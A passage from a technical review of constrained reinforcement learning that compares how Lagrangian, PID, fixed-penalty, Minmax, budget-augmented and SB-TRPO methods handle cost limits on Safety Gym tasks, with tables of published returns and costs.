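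Fixed weights have not come close to this tolerance on any task where the limit matters. On Walker2d, a normalized weight of 0.53 was far too low and 1.19 was too high. The two ranges aren't quite comparable, since nobody has applied a 90% rule to the step sizes and "relatively high" is a judgment from the curves. But a designer who guesses to the nearest power of ten would probably find a workable K_I on DoggoGoal2, and probably not a workable fixed weight.

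The wide range depends on K_P, which Stooke and colleagues chose by hand. Their two nonzero values of K_P differ by only a factor of four, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about tolerance to K_P than about tolerance to K_I. They also don't report a sweep of the starting multiplier.

Like a fixed weight, the gains depend on the units of reward and cost. A designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must also multiply the starting value and all three gains by ten to get the same training run. The appendix confirms this for the step size, K_I. The learning dynamics were the same with K_I = 0.1 and rewards multiplied by 10, K_I = 0.01 and the original rewards, and K_I = 0.001 and rewards divided by 10. The gradient normalization described earlier removes this dependence. Stooke and colleagues also tried comparing how far the reward and cost updates each move the policy's action probabilities,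 instead of comparing gradient lengths. That worked too, but less uniformly.

Normalization was off in the main sweeps, so it can't explain the thousandfold range. However, those sweeps divided every policy update by 1 + λ, including updates for the plain Lagrangian baseline. This division keeps a large λ from producing oversized steps, so an implementation without it might tolerate high gains less well.

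### The right cost with the wrong return

The loss of return at high K_I suggests that step size affects more than the route to the solution. Stooke and colleagues examined this loss on DoggoButton1, comparing K_I = 0.1 without a proportional term to K_I = 0.001 with and without one. With K_I = 0.1, the oscillations in cost disappeared, but the multiplier swung between its extremes from one iteration to the next. The update uses only reward at one extreme and only cost at the other, so the agent kept switching between two objectives. With K_I = 0.001 and the proportional term, the multiplier stayed relatively steady and the agent could learn about reward at every iteration.

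Sootla and colleagues warn that too large an integral gain can cause oscillations. On DoggoButton1 at K_I = 0.1, the cost was smooth, but the oscillation had moved to the weight. Someone who checked only whether the cost was near the limit would have judged this setting the best of the three.

*CSPO* reports a larger loss of the same kind. It ran the gradient update (PPO-Lag) and a PID version as baselines under a limit of 25. Its parameter list gives the two baselines identical settings and includes no PID gains.

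| Task | Gradient: return; cost | PID: return; cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78; 22.0 | 6.36; 25.1 |
| PointButton | 9.05; 24.1 | 1.39; 24.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.70; 26.8 | 6.23; 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.52; 25.8 | −1.36; 32.7 |
| Ant | 3,134; 24.3 | 3,190; 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,415; 25.5 | 6,417; 26.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841; 24.6 | 2,798; 24.2 |
| Hopper | 607; 22.6 | 1,579; 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 64; 30.5 | 67; 24.7 |

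On the five locomotion tasks, PID does at least as well as the gradient update, and it does much better on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On PointGoal, PointButton and CarGoal, it keeps the cost within about one unit of the limit, but its return is only 15% to 29% of the gradient update's. These agents are far below the return–cost frontier, whereas an ideally trained agent with a fixed weight would be on it.

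PointGoal is also one of the tasks on which Stooke and colleagues found PI control, the version without a derivative term, to be robust. The most likely explanation is that the gains used for this table suited the locomotion tasks but not the navigation tasks, though the two studies also used different networks and batch sizes. If so, PID control has its own tuning problem, which checking cost alone would not reveal. Spoor and colleagues also used a single PID configuration on every task, and found that none of PID, the gradient update and the best fixed weights consistently performed best.

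*CSPO* also measured how long each violation lasted, in epochs of 20,000 steps. PID's violations were shorter on average than the gradient update's on seven of the nine tasks. They lasted 9 epochs instead of 26 on HalfCheetah, and 9 instead of 21 on Hopper. But PID was above the limit more often on seven tasks, judging by the violation counts, which appear to be numbers of epochs. PID's counts ranged only from 108 to 148 per run across the tasks, while the gradient update's ranged from 28 to 214. This is about what one would expect if PID keeps the cost close to the limit on every task, so that ordinary noise repeatedly pushes it over.

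### Starting values

If the starting value of λ affects only the route, its influence should fade as training continues. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that makes this precise. Let λ₀ be the starting value, λ* the optimal multiplier, ζ the multiplier's step size and K the number of updates. The best multiplier found during training then falls short of the optimal one, as measured by the value of the penalized problem, by at most

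(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ζK) + ζG²/2 + average policy error,

where G depends on the size of the costs and the limit. The policy error is how far each update leaves the policy from the best one for the current λ.

The first term contains the starting value and shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 1 and ζ = 0.01, it is 0.05 after 1,000 updates and 0.005 after 10,000. The second term doesn't shrink with more training, so a large step size keeps the bound loose however long the run. The third may not shrink either, if the policy never catches up with the changing weight. The bound also applies only to the best multiplier of the run, which may not be the last. Even the right multiplier doesn't guarantee the right policy when the frontier is straight. Even in theory, then, the starting value does less harm than the step size.

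*CSPO* reports partly similar results. It tests different starting multipliers for PPO-Lag and for its new method, which adds a squared hinge to an adaptive multiplier. The new method reached similar final returns and costs with starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but a starting value of 0.1 lowered returns and persistently left part of the cost allowance unused. PPO-Lag was more sensitive to the starting value. High values often made it too conservative, while low ones could cause long periods over the cost limit or oscillating costs.

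Such a lasting effect from a starting λ of 0.1 is odd. At *CSPO*'s default step size of 0.035, one epoch with a cost 3 units above the limit raises λ by 0.105, and one epoch with a cost 3 units below the limit would reduce a λ of 0.1 to zero. Unless the code changes λ more slowly than the published rule, the multipliers themselves should have become nearly equal within a few epochs.

The difference may instead come from what the policy learned during those epochs. An agent that becomes cautious early can stay below the limit, and its λ then falls to zero and stays there. This is the second resting point of the update rule, and a poor policy can reach it. The agent then trains on reward alone, but it may not unlearn the poor behavior it has settled into. Tessler and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for heavy fixed weights. The difference could also be chance, since *CSPO* reports these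 runs as learning curves without a table of final values.

### Runs that never settle

*CSPO* also tried four step sizes for each method. For the new method, step size mainly affected early training, not final performance, as the distinction predicts. For PPO-Lag, a poor step size produced larger oscillations and less stable training. If the oscillations continue to the end, the measured final performance depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

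Zhang and colleagues found the multiplier's step size to be a serious weakness of two methods in their SafeRL-Kit comparison, both of which learn from stored experience. Off-policy Lagrangian has one multiplier, while Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) uses a neural network to assign a multiplier to every state. They varied the step size for the first method on a speed-limit task and for the second on the MetaDrive driving simulator. The oscillating multiplier caused noticeable deviations in the learning curves, and a larger step size could "degrade the performance dramatically", especially for FAC. They recommend a step size far below the policy's learning rate, and in their main experiments they used 0.00001 for the multiplier and 0.0003 for the policy.

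Even at that setting, the single multiplier did badly on SpeedLimit. After training, 27% of steps were unsafe (95% confidence interval ±14 percentage points), compared with 0.03% on Stabilization. The target in the rule for λ corresponds to about 0.1% unsafe steps in a long episode, so λ should still have been rising at 27%, unless the learned cost estimates were far off. Only 8% of steps were unsafe over the whole of training, so the agents had been safer earlier. The unsafe rate may have been oscillating and on its way up when training ended, or the agents may have learned to run fast only late in training, before the multiplier could respond.

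If the step size K_I is too small, λ can't reach the right value before training ends. With a K_I of zero, λ is a fixed weight equal to its starting value. λ falls short whenever K_I times the excess cost times the number of updates is less than the change it needs. Suppose λ has to rise from 0 to 1, the cost stays 25 above the limit while it does, and there are 500 updates, as in *CSPO*'s runs. K_I must then be at least 0.00008. Below that, the agent ends training over the limit for the same reason as an agent with a fixed weight that is too low. The two kinds of sensitivity are separate only if training lasts long enough for λ to reach the right value.

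Keeping the multiplier slow protects learning but makes training less safe. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. A fast multiplier makes training safer but hinders learning. The proportional term eases this conflict because it allows a quick response to violations without a large K_I.

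Step sizes from different papers are not comparable, however. Stooke and colleagues update λ once per batch of 13,312 steps. If SafeRL-Kit's multiplier changes at every step, its step size of 0.00001 adds up to 0.13 over the same number of steps, although the two programs measure cost differently. Copying a value of K_I along with the rest of a code base is safer than copying only the number.

### Adapting the remaining settings

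One response to these difficulties is to adapt more of the settings. Chen and colleagues adjust the policy's learning rate to the current multiplier. A heavy λ makes the training objective steeper, so the same learning rate produces larger and less reliable steps. Let L_R and L_C be limits on how quickly the gradients of return and cost can change. From two different bounds on the policy error, they derive the rates

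1/(2L) and μ/(2L²), where L = L_R + λL_C

and μ measures how strongly the objective curves around its optimum. If L_R and L_C are both 1, raising λ from 1 to 5 triples L, which cuts the first rate to a third and the second to a ninth. The derivation assumes that the objective has a single, bowl-shaped optimum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally false in reinforcement learning and suggest that it may hold near a local optimum.

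They tested a practical version with two Lagrangian methods on four tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, another suite of simulated robots. It matched or outperformed constant learning rates and trained more stably. But the designer now has to set five numbers instead of one λ: two constants for the learning-rate rule and three PID gains. They report that results were robust to the choice of the two constants, which would make replacing λ worthwhile.

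Sootla and colleagues adapt the cost limit instead. Their method, Simmer, starts with a strict limit and gradually relaxes it towards the real one, because they observed that stricter limits lead to smaller bursts of cost during training. One version uses a PI controller to move the limit, and tightens it again if costs get too high. It can stabilize training and improve performance under a limit on the average cost. It also requires a schedule of reference limits, two gains and a maximum change per update, in addition to the underlying method's settings. Sootla and colleagues note that designers usually choose such gains by tuning, guided by some rules of thumb.

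Results with fixed weights also depend on the learning rate. To motivate their method, Chen and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with the multiplier λ frozen at 1 or 5 on a car-running task with a cost limit of 10, using five runs per setting. At λ = 5, a policy learning rate of 0.0003 gave better results than 0.0006. At λ = 1, the higher rate was better, and the agent exceeded the limit with the lower one. A designer who tested λ = 1 only at 0.0003 would have concluded that the weight was too light, even though doubling the learning rate would have improved the result without changing λ.

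## Penalties when no violation is allowed

The main objection to a fixed weight, that it also penalizes cost the limit allows, does not apply when the cost limit d is zero, because no cost is allowed. Cost is never negative, so max(0, J_C − d) equals J_C, and a hinge penalty with coefficient κ becomes a fixed weight of λ = κ. In theory, any fixed weight above the exactness threshold then works.

Suppose an agent can earn a return of 40 at zero cost and at most 2 more for each unit of cost. With any penalty weight above 2, the optimal policy has zero cost and a return of 40. On the square-root frontier from the earlier example, the slope becomes infinite as cost approaches zero, so the optimal cost of 25/λ² shrinks as the weight λ grows but never reaches zero. A large penalty can therefore act as a hard constraint only if the extra return per unit of cost is bounded.

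### A penalty that is always large enough

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love et al., 2023) calculates how large the penalty has to be in tasks where an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. It calls a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. That probability may still be above zero. For example, an agent following a safe policy on a slippery floor next to lava will sometimes fall in.

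Their Minmax penalty is the reward that the agent receives on entering an unsafe state:

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/C}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. The diameter, D, is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, C, is the smallest difference between any two policies in their chance of ending safely, measured in the state where they differ most. Two equally safe routes would make C zero, so the definition makes sense only if it ignores such ties. C is 1 when actions have deterministic effects and approaches 0 as outcomes become random.

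As with the hinge threshold, the penalty must outweigh anything a less safe policy could gain. In some state, such a policy has a chance of ending badly that is at least C higher, so a penalty of size P lowers its return by at least C·P on average. It can gain at most (R_max − R_min)·D, the difference between the best and worst reward at every step of the longest episode, where D is the length of that episode. If P exceeds (R_max − R_min)·D/C, the average loss is larger than any possible gain. With a reward of −0.1 per step, 1 at the goal, and D = 20, the threshold is a penalty of −22 if C is 1 and −220 if C is 0.1.

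The Minmax penalty is always enough, but it isn't always the smallest penalty that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any lighter penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which can't be true in general. If one action leads straight to a goal worth 1 and another to a hazard worth 0, the agent avoids the hazard without any penalty, although the formula gives −1. In their four-state example, a lighter penalty that left out D still produced safe policies when outcomes were nearly random.

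### Estimating it during training

Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing the outcomes of every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead use the value function, the learning algorithm's estimate of future reward from each state. They replace D·R_min with the lowest value estimated so far, V_min, and D·R_max with the highest, V_max. They set C to 1, so the penalty is min(R_min, V_min − V_max). For example, if the estimates have ranged from −2 to 5, entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −7.

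Because V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest values so far, the penalty can grow but never shrink. A larger penalty can also lower V_min, which makes the penalty larger still. If V_max is 5 and the agent learns that a state near a hazard is worth −6, V_min drops to −6 and the penalty becomes −11. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this growth to make up for setting C to 1 in environments with random outcomes. But if some state leads unavoidably to a hazard, the rule doesn't limit the growth. With V_max still at 5, the penalty could go from −5 to −10 to −15 and so on.

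They first tested the estimate on a small grid in which the agent must walk around a wall to a goal without stepping in lava. They compared penalties between −5 and 0, with a 25% chance that a random action replaced the chosen one. Heavy penalties slowed learning, and light ones led to unsafe policies. The learned penalty gave a good balance between learning speed and safety. When they made actions less reliable, the algorithm learned a heavier penalty, but failures still increased because the agent started next to the lava. These results are averages over 70 runs.

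### Two versions of PointGoal1

For a harder test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified Safety Gym's PointGoal1, in which the Point robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. In their version, PointGoal1-Hard, touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They added the Minmax penalty to TRPO and compared it with ordinary TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, using ten seeds. Even ordinary TRPO is trained with a fixed penalty here, since a collision loses the robot 1 plus all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

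All three baselines earned high returns but crashed relatively often, usually after a short, risky drive. The Minmax version crashed far less often and still completed the task, though with a lower return. In another task, with one large hazard, random disturbances to its actions had little effect on failures or return.

In the original PointGoal1, entering a hazard doesn't end the episode, which always lasts 1,000 steps. The Minmax version still had a better safety record during training than the baselines, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The theory doesn't apply in this environment, because it assumes the agent can enter an unsafe state only once per episode.

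The repeated penalty probably explains the lost reward. The formula sets a penalty large enough to outweigh everything else in an episode, but in the original task the agent receives it on every step inside a hazard. If the penalty is −30 and the agent needs ten steps to cross, it loses 300. The value of the starting point then falls towards −300, and the next penalty is at least that large.

The comparison also depends on the cost limit, and it is fair only when the limit is 0. The main test on PointGoal1-Hard gave TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO this limit, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues found to work best. A second test used 25. A robot that can touch a hazard only once per episode has a cost of at most 1 under Safety Gym's default rule, so it can never exceed a limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore does not raise its multiplier in the second test, and its crashes there cannot be used to judge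 Lagrangian methods.

On the original task, the baselines had a limit of 25, while the Minmax version was meant to avoid hazards altogether. Its cost and return should therefore both be lower even if both methods worked perfectly. Baselines with a limit of 0 would have made a better comparison. Together, the two tasks suggest that a learned penalty can work well when a violation is a single, final event, and poorly when the agent can commit many violations. Good results aren't guaranteed even when a violation is final, since most agents in the zero-budget Doom tasks learned to do nothing.

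### Letting the agent see what it has spent

Another approach adds the cost accumulated so far to what the agent observes. Suppose the limit is two units of cost per episode, and taking a shortcut adds one. An agent that observes only its position has to treat the shortcut the same way whether it has accumulated no cost or already reached the limit. If it also observes the accumulated cost, it can take the shortcut until it reaches the limit and go around afterwards.

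Including the running total of cost in the agent's observations also makes a penalty for exceeding the limit easier to learn from. Without the total, the same action in the same place is penalized only some of the time, for reasons the agent can't observe. Its value estimates average the two cases, so the penalty acts much like an ordinary fixed weight on every unit of cost. If the agent observes the total, it can learn when the action will be penalized.

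*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* subtracts λ times the whole episode cost from an episode's reward if the cost exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. With a limit of 2 and λ = 5, an episode with a cost of 2 loses nothing, and one with a cost of 2.5 loses 12.5. This jump gives the agent a strong reason to stay within the limit in each episode rather than on average.

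A finite weight still leaves some probability of a violation. Let G be the difference between the best unconstrained return and the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit c. The paper proves that, for an optimal policy, at most a fraction α of episodes exceed the limit if

λ ≥ G/(αc).

If G is 20 and c is 2, a weight of 200 is enough for α = 5%, and a weight of 1,000 is enough for 1%. The formula does not work when the limit is zero, but its proof still shows that the average cost is at most G/λ. If G is 20 and every violation costs at least 1, a weight of 400 keeps violations to at most 5% of episodes.

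The experiments tested fixed weights of 0, 0.001, 1, 5 and 10. In GridWorld, an 8-by-8 grid with 18 pits, the agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Each pit has a cost between 1 and 1.5, and the limit of 2 allows the agent to cross one pit. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all performed well, while 0.001 was close to having no penalty. In Highway, a driving task that limits the time spent speeding in the rightmost lane, the paper names only 1 as a good choice. The larger weights came close to forbidding violations.

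So the penalty weights that worked in GridWorld covered at least a factor of ten, and the real range could extend further in both directions. The agent, Safe SAC, also chose among actions whose predicted total cost stayed within the limit, and this filter probably helped. At λ = 1, crossing two pits loses the agent about 2.5 points, the same as two or three extra steps, which seems too little to justify a long detour. But the filter wasn't enough by itself, since in GridWorld the agent performed well and met the limit only with the penalty switched on.

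Outside this test, Safe SAC varies λ, starting at 2 and multiplying it by 0.95 whenever every recent episode's cost was below the limit, down to a floor of 0.1. Starting with a heavy penalty and relaxing it is the reverse of how adaptive multipliers usually work. According to the paper, the starting value and floor may need tuning for each environment.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also let the agent observe its remaining budget z, which starts at d and falls with each cost. Once z is negative, they replace the reward at every step with a constant penalty n, whatever the agent does, instead of subtracting from the reward. Ideally n would be infinite. They prove that the solution values for finite n approach those for infinite n as n grows, so a large finite n gives an approximation.

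The budget is an input to the policy, so the same policy can work for several limits. Sootla and colleagues report that a policy trained with one budget can generalize to others, and that training with randomly chosen starting budgets produces a single policy for a range of budgets.

However, their penalty has a weakness when n is finite. Once z is negative it can't recover, so the agent receives a penalty of n at every step for the rest of the episode, whether or not it causes more harm. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to avoid further violations after the first. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* avoids this problem by making the penalty proportional to cost, so each further unit of cost reduces the reward by λ.

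### Lagrangian and hinge methods at a limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* gives the broadest comparison at d = 0. It trained ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 20 million steps, with five seeds each, and used the hardest level for the navigation tasks. The table shows average return and cost for five of the existing methods and for the SB-TRPO method.

| Task | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | PID | CPO | P3O | SB-TRPO |
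|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 8.7; 22 | 13; 18 | 1.3; 27 | 0.96; 0.98 | 7.6; 11 | 7.5; 0.28 |
| PointPush | −0.47; 27 | −0.65; 9.3 | −3.4; 13 | −1.6; 5.8 | 0.3; 15 | 0.43; 8.0 |
| CarPush | −0.2; 34 | −0.21; 6.3 | −0.99; 34 | −1.4; 4.2 | 0.38; 28 | 0.53; 14 |
| PointGoal | 2.8; 42 | 0.11; 17 | −2.3; 17 | −1.5; 9.3 | 0.05; 36 | 2.4; 18 |
| CarGoal | 2.6; 54 | 0.29; 16 | −0.79; 23 | −0.89; 13 | 0.73; 40 | 2.1; 18 |
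| Hopper | 890; 2.9 | 160; 2.1 | 1,000; 0.081 | 880; 0.0 | 110; 0.028 | 860; 0.00028 |
| Swimmer | 40; 6.5 | 21; 6.3 | 0.71; 0.044 | −3.8; 0.016 | 110; 0.22 | 49; 0.87 |

On the Push and Goal tasks, no method gets close to zero cost. Although PPO-Lagrangian's limit is set to 0, its average cost is between 27 and 54, which is above even the usual limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian has lower costs but earns almost no reward.

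According to *SB-TRPO*, one reason Lagrangian methods do poorly is that the penalty weight λ can only rise when d = 0, because the measured cost can never be below the limit. These runs started λ at 0.001 and updated it using Adam with a step size of 0.035. If the cost stays fairly steady, Adam moves λ by roughly the step size each time, so λ could climb to about 35 over the 1,000 updates. It would pass through every useful weight without settling at one. A PID controller's proportional term does fall when cost falls, but its accumulated term can still only rise.

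P3O's penalty is the same as a fixed-weight penalty when the cost limit is zero, so its results are also evidence about fixed weights. *SB-TRPO* lists κ = 10 for P3O and describes the coefficient as rising to a fixed ceiling. On Swimmer, P3O did better than every other method, with a low cost and more than twice the return of SB-TRPO. On Hopper, P3O had almost no cost but a return of only 110, while CPO had a return of 880 and no cost.

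A poorly chosen coefficient can't explain the Hopper result. CPO's policy has a higher return and a lower cost than P3O's, so it scores higher on the penalized objective at every positive weight. SB-TRPO's policies also beat P3O's on both measures on Hopper and all four Push and Goal tasks. In each case, P3O's training failed to find a policy that scores higher on its own objective. When the cost limit is zero, no weight is too heavy in principle, but training can still get stuck in practice.

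SB-TRPO replaces the cost weight with a required cost reduction. At each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction a small policy change could achieve and requires a fraction β of it. If the largest possible reduction is 4 and β is 0.75, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 3 and can otherwise be chosen to raise the reward. The experiments used β = 0.75 on every task, after a search from 0.6 to 0.9. Higher values gave safer policies with lower returns, so β still sets a trade-off, but its range is narrower than a cost weight usually needs.

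Allowing a little cost didn't solve the problem for the older methods. With a limit of 15, the share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 0.1% for CPO on Swimmer and from 81% to 44% for TRPO-Lagrangian on CarCircle. Rewards improved modestly on the harder tasks and hardly at all on the easier ones. *SB-TRPO* argues that a positive limit is a poor substitute for a limit of zero when any violation would be catastrophic, because the agent will incur whatever cost it is allowed.

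### Equal averages, unequal risks

*SB-TRPO* also reports the share of episodes with no violation, which shows that the same average cost can come from a few episodes with high costs or many with low costs. TRPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 6.3 on both CarPush and Swimmer. On CarPush, 89% of its episodes have no violations, so the other 11% must have an average cost of about 57. On Swimmer, only 33% have no violations, and the rest have an average cost of about 9.

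Both results would be well under a limit of 25, as would TRPO-Lagrangian's average of 17 on PointGoal. About one in five of its episodes there has a violation, and those episodes have an average cost of about 81. SB-TRPO, which is designed for zero cost, still has a violation in about a third of its episodes on the Goal tasks. On PointGoal, its average cost is 18 overall and about 56 in the episodes with violations. These figures are approximate because they treat the published averages as if they came from one set of episodes.

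Averages that depend on a few bad episodes are also unstable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, evaluated their final policies twice, once ending each episode when the robot succeeded and once letting it continue with a new goal. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on CarPush2 was 54.0 in the first evaluation and 4.2 in the second. It succeeded in only 1% of episodes, so the different ending rule can hardly account for the gap. With four seeds and 50 episodes each, one episode in which the robot is stuck in a hazard for 1,000 steps adds 5 to the average, so ten such episodes would explain the difference.

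### What a planner can do on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues provide evidence that, in Safety Gym's Push tasks, safe policies can achieve higher returns than the low ones seen at a limit of zero. They trained an agent to choose only where the robot should go next. A separate planner computes a path to that point that avoids the obstacles, and a third component follows the path.

They compared it with five other methods at a limit of 0, on six tasks with four types of robot. Success means the box reaches the goal.

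| Task | PPO-Lag: success; cost | TRPO-Lag: success; cost | CPO: success; cost | With planner: success; cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 1%; 1.4 | 5%; 0.0 | 11%; 28.0 | 55%; 0.0 |
| PointPush1 | 0%; 8.3 | 8%; 1.4 | 77%; 5.0 | 84%; 0.0 |
| CarPush1 | 2%; 2.3 | 11%; 3.6 | 83%; 14.4 | 88%; 0.0 |
| AntPush1 | 0%; 0.0 | 0%; 0.0 | 2%; 9.4 | 79%; 0.5 |
| PointPush2 | 3%; 4.8 | 2%; 4.7 | 40%; 27.4 | 57%; 0.0 |
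| CarPush2 | 1%; 54.0 | 0%; 7.3 | 38%; 41.6 | 58%; 0.3 |

The Lagrangian methods almost never finished the task. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training under the strict limit and contrast it with earlier work at a limit of 25. They didn't compare the two limits themselves, so the limit's effect can't be separated from other differences between the studies. CPO often succeeded, but with violations. The planner's results show that policies with near-zero cost and a high success rate exist on these tasks, so there were good policies for training with a sufficiently heavy penalty to find.

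The planner had an advantage over the other methods because it assumes that obstacles don't move and is given their approximate positions and information about which objects are safe to touch. With exact positions, its return on MassPush1 rose from 4.3 to 10.0. The planner took about 0.08 seconds on average to choose an action, nearly 500 times as long as the Lagrangian methods or CPO.

A test with a real robot arm shows again why zero cost alone isn't a useful measure of success. In ten layouts, neither the planner nor TRPO-Lagrangian touched a hazard. The planner pushed the box to the goal eight times, but TRPO-Lagrangian never did.

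### Violations during training

The discussion above mainly concerns the trained policy. During training, an agent must commit some violations to learn from any penalty. The Minmax algorithm's first penalties may also be very small, because R_min, R_max and both value extremes start at zero. Minmax still had far fewer failures over the whole of training on PointGoal1-Hard than the algorithms it was compared with.

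*SB-TRPO* does not cover safety during training and assumes that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm. The trained policy will stay safe on a real robot only if the simulator resembles reality closely enough.

Even the planner violated constraints while its agent was learning. The planner solves its own constrained problem, with multipliers on smoothness and obstacle avoidance. Yang and colleagues fixed these multipliers during training to save computation and encourage exploration. At test time, they let the planner adjust the multipliers for each path, and violations fell. They present this as a practical choice, not an experiment on fixed weights, and the agent had also finished learning by then. Still, the fixed multipliers didn't reliably enforce the constraint, even though the planner knew roughly where the obstacles were.

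Yang and colleagues also tried Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, which had prevented every violation in the simple ball and spaceship tasks. On PointPush1, the safety layer did no better than the planner on reward or cost after a million random steps to train its model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost model.
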